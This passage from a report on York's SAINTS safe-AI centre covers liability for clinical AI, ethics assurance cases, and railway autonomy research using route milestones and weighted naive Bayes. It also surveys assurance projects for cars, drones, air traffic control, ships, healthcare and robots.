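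Under the law of negligence, the doctor is the easiest person for a patient to sue. A patient who sues the developer for a faulty product has to identify and prove the defect, which is expensive when the model is opaque. As Lawton and colleagues read the Consumer Protection Act 1987, software supplied without hardware does not seem to count as a product in England and Wales. Where the Act applies, the court considers whether the product was defective when the producer supplied it, so the Act may not cover a fault introduced by later retraining. A claim against the doctor needs less evidence. The hospital usually pays, but only after the doctor is found to be at fault. The doctor can try to recover money from the developer, but the contract may rule that out.

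Fear of blame may also change how doctors work. In interviews for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), physicians wondered whether to keep different records when they used AI, and worried that lack of time would lead them to follow its advice without thinking.

Lawton and colleagues want doctors to remain responsible, but would change the tool's role so that doctors have enough understanding and control to accept that responsibility fairly. The diabetes tool could predict the effects of each treatment and leave the choice to the doctor and patient. Lawton and colleagues' 2025 white paper goes further and advises hospitals to wait until Parliament reforms product liability before using tools that recommend treatments.

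However, it is hard to keep information separate from advice. The white paper warns hospitals that if their rules require a caesarean above a certain risk score, the score is in effect a recommendation. The change also would not settle who pays when the information is wrong.

The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against negligence claims, has taken up the argument. Its foundation paid for the mock consultations, and the society has an obvious interest in moving some of the liability to developers. The society's *Closing the AI liability gap* extends the concern to tools that take notes or decide which patients are most urgent, because these also influence a doctor's reasoning. The society wants the law to treat AI tools as products, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*.

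Compensation is only part of accountability. Jia and colleagues distinguish giving an explanation from facing the consequences. Someone who serves as a liability sink may face the consequences of a decision they cannot explain. The lack of an explanation also makes it harder to learn from the error. Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians often cope with having harmed a patient by working out what to do differently, which they cannot do if nobody knows why the AI went wrong.

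### Ethics assurance cases

A safety case for the ventilator tool might show that it rarely causes injury without showing whether its use is fair to patients or staff. York researchers have therefore adapted the safety case to ethics. Preston and colleagues describe the result as a framework for communicating enough confidence that a system is ethically acceptable overall in its intended context. The BIG argument includes this ethical reasoning alongside the technical evidence.

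The main claim for the ventilator tool might be that its use in a particular unit is ethically acceptable. Four principles familiar from medical ethics could supply the claims beneath it:

| Principle | Claim | Possible evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing good | Patients spend less time on ventilators | A trial in similar units | Staff ignore the tool |
| Avoiding harm | No more patients need the tube put back | Records of failed removals | Failures rise after an update |
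| Respecting autonomy | Doctors can disagree with the tool | Staff reject planted errors in exercises | Managers question every disagreement |
| Justice | No group of patients bears most of the errors | Results by ethnicity, age and sex | Too few patients in one group to tell |

These claims can conflict. If the tool shortened ventilation for most patients but failed more often for one group, the first claim would be true and the last false. Writing both down shows the conflict, but someone still has to decide whether the arrangement is acceptable, and patients and managers may disagree.

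Safety engineers also have to decide which of these problems they should address. Habli and McDermid favour focusing on physical, psychological and environmental harm, and counting discrimination or misinformation where it contributes to such harm. By this standard, a screening service that works less well for patients with dark skin would be a safety problem. A biased sentencing tool would be harder to classify because its link to physical or psychological harm is less direct.

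### Law and the human sciences at SAINTS

Several of the people behind this work now help run SAINTS. Phillip Morgan, a co-author of the liability paper, leads its legal training, and Jo Iacovides, who worked on the mock consultations, is its research lead. Because the studies had other funders, they are evidence of the expertise staff bring to the centre rather than of its students' findings.

In May 2025, York invited people with a background in law to apply for a funded SAINTS place. The advertisement, the University of York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), raises the questions of how law should reduce harm from AI, how it should help distribute the risks and benefits between social groups, and how existing rights and duties should apply, but it does not set a thesis topic.

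The student project closest to this theme is Prenika Anand's, on the psychological safety of AI for older adults. Habli and McDermid say that safety engineers have paid serious attention to psychological harm only in the past two decades or so, and their examples are mostly of professionals under strain, such as air traffic controllers and clinicians. Older people using AI at home would be different, since they may have no training, no colleagues to consult and nobody whose job is to take over.

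## Projects in transport, healthcare and robotics

Habli writes in *Why safe AI needs diversity* that SAINTS offered 11 places in its first year and 13 in its second. Few of those students appear to have published yet, though at least two papers acknowledge the centre's grant. One, by Feakins and colleagues, is about the most capable general-purpose models, so the railway paper is the clearest example of student work in a particular industry. Most other activity in these fields is either a SAINTS partnership with a company or research by York staff outside the centre.

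### Describing a railway route

*Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*, which the SAINTS student Poppy Fynes co-wrote, deals with trains on main lines. Main lines are open to more kinds of hazard than the closed lines used by driverless metros, and European railway standards give developers no clear path for using machine learning to control a train.

Suitable data is scarce too. British train drivers should be able to see a signal for four to eight seconds before they pass it, which at 125 miles per hour is a distance of 220 to 440 metres. Hunter and colleagues trained an object detector on OSDaR23, a public set of German railway images, and tested it on pictures of green British signals taken from 400 metres, but it produced no valid detection. They attribute this to the resolution of the training images and the small size of distant signals. If a camera has a 60-degree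 field of view and takes pictures 2,048 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 23 centimetres at that distance, so a signal lamp may fill only one pixel. The test was small, and differences between German and British signals may have contributed to the result.

Hunter and colleagues therefore gave up on a universal detector and made use of how little a railway route changes. Engineers usually start from an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a particular automated system is designed to work. For a driverless train, these might be daylight, dry rails and speeds up to 60 miles per hour. An operational domain model (ODM) describes the hazards that any system would meet in a given environment. For the same line, it would include darkness, wet leaves and a signal half hidden by a bridge. A manufacturer can leave wet leaves out of its ODD, but they stay in the ODM, and somebody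 has to decide what the train does when it meets them.

Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025), in *Insights from Railway Professionals*, give another reason for preferring the ODM, which is that it lists each condition only once. With an ODD, engineers ask whether the train can run in rain, in darkness, and in both together, so ten conditions, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations. Engineers using an ODM still need a way to find the combinations that matter, because rain at night can cover a camera lens with reflections that neither rain nor darkness would cause alone.

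In the railway paper, Hunter and colleagues turned a simplified ODM into a state machine, a diagram in which the train is always in one of a few driving states. Milestones are the events that move it from one state to another. For example, when a platform edge comes into view, the train switches from cruising to its station approach. The milestone determines when the change happens but not how hard to brake, so they asked a railway professional who knew the route which information mattered most in each state.

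### Weighting the evidence

They used this advice in a model that predicts the next power or brake input from readings such as speed, speed limit and rate of acceleration. Their starting point was naive Bayes, a standard method that treats the readings as independent of one another. For each possible input I, it multiplies the input's prior probability, P(I), by the likelihood of each reading o given that input, P(o | I). It then picks the input with the highest product. Hunter and colleagues raised each likelihood to a weight, w, that depends on the current state:

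Î = arg max over I of P(I) × ∏ P(o | I)^w(o)

In naive Bayes every weight is 1. In the Cruise state, where the train holds its speed near the limit, speed has a weight of 1.5 and rate of acceleration a weight of 0.1. A likelihood of 0.5 therefore becomes 0.35 for speed and 0.93 for rate of acceleration. A factor close to 1 hardly affects the product, and a weight of zero removes the reading.

The weights can change which input the model predicts. Suppose power and brake have equal prior probabilities. The current speed has a likelihood of 0.5 if the next input is brake and 0.25 if it is power, while the rate of acceleration has likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.6. Naive Bayes gives brake a score of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and power a score of 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so it predicts power. With the Cruise weights, brake scores about 0.30 and power about 0.12, so the model predicts brake.

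Hunter and colleagues used OpenBVE, a simulator for train enthusiasts, to collect more than two million data points from 25 runs between Swalwell Junction and Newcastle. They compared naive Bayes with two versions of the weighted model, one of which also received the previous input.

| State | Task | Naive Bayes | Weighted | Weighted, with previous input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Hold speed near the limit | 65–75% | about 80% | about 90% |
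| AWS | Acknowledge a warning at a signal | about 99% | about 99% | about 99% |
| Engine check | Confirm that power and brake are at zero | about 65% | about 60% | about 85% |
| Brake change | Slow down | about 85% | 95–99% | 82–99% |
| Speed change | Regain speed after a drop | about 85% | 95–99% | 82–99% |

The weights helped in three of the five states. The previous input further improved results in Cruise, but it made braking less consistent because the model corrected too little when the power and brake settings were low. On a real train, less consistent braking could matter more than the improvement in Cruise.

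### From the simulator to a real train

The percentages measure how often the model predicted the right input, not how safely it would drive. A wrong prediction might mean a slightly late return to full power or a train going too fast, and in Cruise the failures usually involved overspeeding.

The results may also overstate how well the method works. One professional supplied the weights, and the researchers tuned them for the best results without describing a separate set of test runs. The two million data points come from only 25 runs, or about 80,000 per run, and readings taken moments apart are nearly identical. As evidence of how the method would perform on a new journey, they are therefore closer to 25 examples than to two million. All the runs followed one route. The 90% figure should also be compared with the score of a simple rule that repeats the last input, but the paper does not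 include this comparison. Such a rule would score well whenever a driver leaves the controls alone, although it would never start to brake.

OpenBVE gave the model the train's exact position and a perfect memory of earlier inputs. Hunter and colleagues have struggled to reproduce that memory outside the simulator, and they say it is still unclear how a real train would detect that it had passed a milestone.

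A missed milestone could be dangerous. In the Cruise state, the weight on the speed limit set by signals is zero, which is reasonable as long as reaching a signal always moves the train into another state. If a real train missed the signal, it would stay in Cruise and the signal would not affect the model's choice. The failed detection at 400 metres shows this is a practical concern. A safety case would need strong evidence that the train recognises its milestones, and the paper does not present a complete safety case.

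Hunter and colleagues are also trying milestones in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Most such methods discount future rewards exponentially. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, a signal five minutes away counts for 0.99^300, or about 5% of its value, so a model may learn to neglect it. A rule that discounts long delays less, such as 1/(1 + 0.01t), where t is the delay in seconds, would keep 25%. The researchers describe their early experiments with non-exponential discounting as encouraging but exploratory.

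### What railway staff said

*Insights from Railway Professionals* is a York study with no SAINTS author. Hunter and colleagues interviewed eight current and former railway staff, including drivers, route designers and union safety officers, to test three assumptions: that technology from cars will work on trains, that the railway is ready for autonomy, and that the industry knows how to measure safety.

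The interviewees all said that driving a train differs fundamentally from driving a car. A car driver can react to signals as they appear, but a train driver has to know beforehand where the signals and level crossings are. Learning a new route takes weeks or months of riding in the cab, followed by an exam. This supports the choice to model one route at a time. The interviewees did not want to remove drivers, but they liked the idea of technology that helps drivers read signs and signals. The researchers found the interviewees through ASLEF, a rail union, so the sample may over-represent people with a stake in keeping drivers.

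Their definitions of safety varied by job. Drivers talked about getting from A to B without hitting anyone, and designers talked about following the rules. Both judge safety largely by past experience, which helps little with a new line or a new kind of train. One union officer pointed out that closing a line can increase overall risk, because some passengers will drive instead. A safety case that covered only the train would not include the added risk from driving.

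The same officer mentioned the derailment at Stonehaven in Scotland, where a train hit debris from old earthworks. A drain meant to protect the line was not up to standard. A better camera in the cab would probably not have helped, because the shape of the land made it impractical to detect the debris early. Hunter and colleagues conclude that anyone who automates a train has to understand the signallers, guards, track designers and weather forecasters it depends on.

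### Cars and uncrewed aircraft

Kim Littler, a SAINTS student, wanted to do research informed by industry, and Habli says the centre added a supervisor from Jaguar Land Rover to her team. He does not say what her research is about.

York has also advertised a doctoral place on automated driving, with funding from the Bosch Research Foundation that still needed the foundation's final approval. AcademicJobs' *Model-based assurance of AI for safety-critical applications* places it in the Department of Computer Science and does not mention SAINTS. The project would investigate whether a "structural causal world model" can generate monitors that check a self-driving car's decisions in a formally verifiable way.

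Such a model records causes and effects along with their probabilities. It might record that rain lengthens braking distance and that low sun makes pedestrians harder to see. The car's neural network would provide fast, intuitive responses, and the monitors would check them by reasoning from these facts.

The student would first use the model to generate tests, concentrating on rare conditions likely to cause dangerous behaviour, and to estimate the remaining risk. Suppose low sun on a wet road accounts for 1% of encounters with pedestrians, and the car fails in 2 of every 1,000 such encounters in simulation. This condition then contributes 0.01 × 0.002, or one failure in 50,000 encounters. If the true share is 3%, the contribution triples, so the estimate depends on knowing how common the condition is.

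The second use is monitoring on the road. If the car behaves differently from the model's prediction, the monitor raises an alarm and engineers look for a missing fact. This would catch some unexpected behaviour, but a monitor that relies on the car's own cameras could miss the same pedestrian that the neural network misses.

In a separate industry partnership, York is working with the test-equipment company Keysight on checking the safety of AI in software-defined vehicles (Awan, *Keysight and University of York partner on AI safety validation for SDVs*, September 2026).

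For uncrewed aircraft, the evidence is again an advertisement that does not mention SAINTS. In it, the University of York offers a doctoral place titled *Safety of AI for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, supported by QinetiQ, a defence company that has to assure these aircraft before they enter service. The student would choose one research question. The advertisement gives three examples, the first of which is how to design machine learning so that it yields reliable evidence about its behaviour.

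Another question is how to match the evidence to the seriousness of a failure. The aviation standard DO-178 sorts software into five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. At the higher levels, engineers have to show that their tests exercised the code thoroughly. This works poorly for a neural network, because a single input can run nearly all the code, while the behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers. A student would need to find another measure that becomes stricter from one level to the next.

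The remaining question, about assurance that continues after delivery, is the closest to the SAINTS agenda. QinetiQ wants rapid updates, which again raises the problem of deciding which evidence is still valid after retraining.

### Air traffic control

NATS, which handles about 2.5 million flights a year, is a SAINTS partner. In a University of York interview, Sarah Dow, a research manager at NATS, describes tools that could predict conflicts between aircraft, support controllers' decisions and take over routine tasks. She also mentions security, because future systems will probably run on cloud computers. NATS has set up an AI policy group to consider trust and explainability.

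NATS and York had worked together for about five years before this. In a project called WIZARD, they built a prototype human-AI team for air traffic control. In early 2024, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy announced a project with NATS on assuring automated decision tools. Both projects were York research outside SAINTS, and the second began before SAINTS had any students. The interview gives NATS's reasons for supporting SAINTS but does not describe a student project on air traffic control.

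Air traffic control would be a demanding test of ideas about shared control, because controllers cannot pause the traffic while they work out why a tool has failed. False alarms would also be a problem. If a tool wrongly predicted a conflict for one flight in 1,000, NATS would have about 2,500 false alarms a year, or seven a day. That might be tolerable when spread across many controllers, but each false alarm would give a controller a reason to take the next warning less seriously.

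### Ships

The most definite industry partnership is with DNV, which sets technical standards for ships and checks whether ships meet them. DNV has a £750,000 agreement with the Centre for Assuring Autonomy for a four-year maritime project called "A Star to Steer By". DNV's *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy* says the money will also support two full-time SAINTS students. The York team plans to write safety case patterns for AI navigation and test them on example systems, while DNV checks that the patterns are practical for operators and regulators.

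A pattern is a reusable argument with blanks. One might read, "The vessel keeps at least [distance] from other vessels in [sea area], because it detects them at [range] and can turn or stop in time." A ferry company and a survey company would fill in different values. Patterns save work and make it harder to forget a step, but they can rely on assumptions that are false in a new setting. For example, stopping may be safe in open water but dangerous in a busy shipping lane.

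Oliver Crook will study these patterns, and Andrew Knowles will study AI that uses world models, which predict how a situation will develop. Neither student had started research when DNV visited York in early 2026, according to DNV's *Strengthening Research Collaboration Through Reciprocal Visits*.

Other York researchers are trying to build logical rules into a vessel's control system. The University of York says the vessel would exchange information with people and other ships in clear, logical language, and that no such system exists for maritime use. Rules suit this setting because ships already follow them. When two power-driven vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side must give way. Engineers can prove that a controller obeys this rule whenever it knows about the other vessel, but they need a different kind of evidence to show that its sensors will detect that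 vessel.

York's underwater work is at the demonstrator stage. Its NEMO network is meant to let operators monitor, control and locate underwater equipment. The University of York planned a second phase from September 2026, with a field trial that would produce an underwater communication dataset for research on autonomous systems and their safety. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy presented York's AMLAS and SACE methods to a working group of the International Maritime Organization in November 2023, and the University of York says the shipping industry is gradually adopting them.

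### Healthcare

Prenika Anand is the SAINTS student working in this field. She researches psychological harm, and her supervisors are an AI academic, a professor of mental health and a health scientist. The main public product of her research so far is a podcast, *The Silver lAIning*, which briefs a general audience on AI in older people's lives, from voice assistants to health monitoring at home. She lists financial, psychological, societal and physical harms, including AI-assisted scams and tools that were meant to help but make bias and exclusion worse.

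The podcast can show which problems deserve study but not how common they are. Measuring them would be difficult, partly because one kind of harm can lead to another. In a hypothetical case, a fall detector calls a woman's daughter with a false alarm once a fortnight, and the woman has one real fall a year, so only one call in 27 is real. The woman may become anxious about moving around or stop wearing the device, and her daughter may stop hurrying. The woman could then lie on the floor for hours after a fall, even if tests showed that the detector catches every fall.

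The ventilator studies and the mock consultations come from other research at York. Cynthia Iglesias, a health economist who leads the centre's work on equality and diversity, studies how to evaluate medical devices, including software.

### Robots

The available robotics work comes from York researchers outside the centre. *Fuzzifying the Operational Design Domain*, a paper the University of York announced in April 2026, concerns drones in underground mines, where tunnels are narrow, the light varies and obstacles move. The title refers to fuzzy logic, in which a tunnel can be both "dim" and "dark", each to some degree.

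Using overlapping categories reduces the number of situations to test. If engineers describe a mine by five factors and divide each into ten levels, they have 100,000 combinations. With three overlapping categories for each factor, they have 243. However, a drone that copes with a typical "dim" tunnel may still fail at one particular brightness within that category. A related York project uses AI agents to generate unusual test cases and record how each one supports the safety case.

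Colin Paterson, who leads training at SAINTS, has been building a robotics platform with colleagues at the Institute for Safe Autonomy to try out York's assurance guidance. He told the University of York that he wanted to see how well his ideas work on real machines and to help outside organisations apply them.
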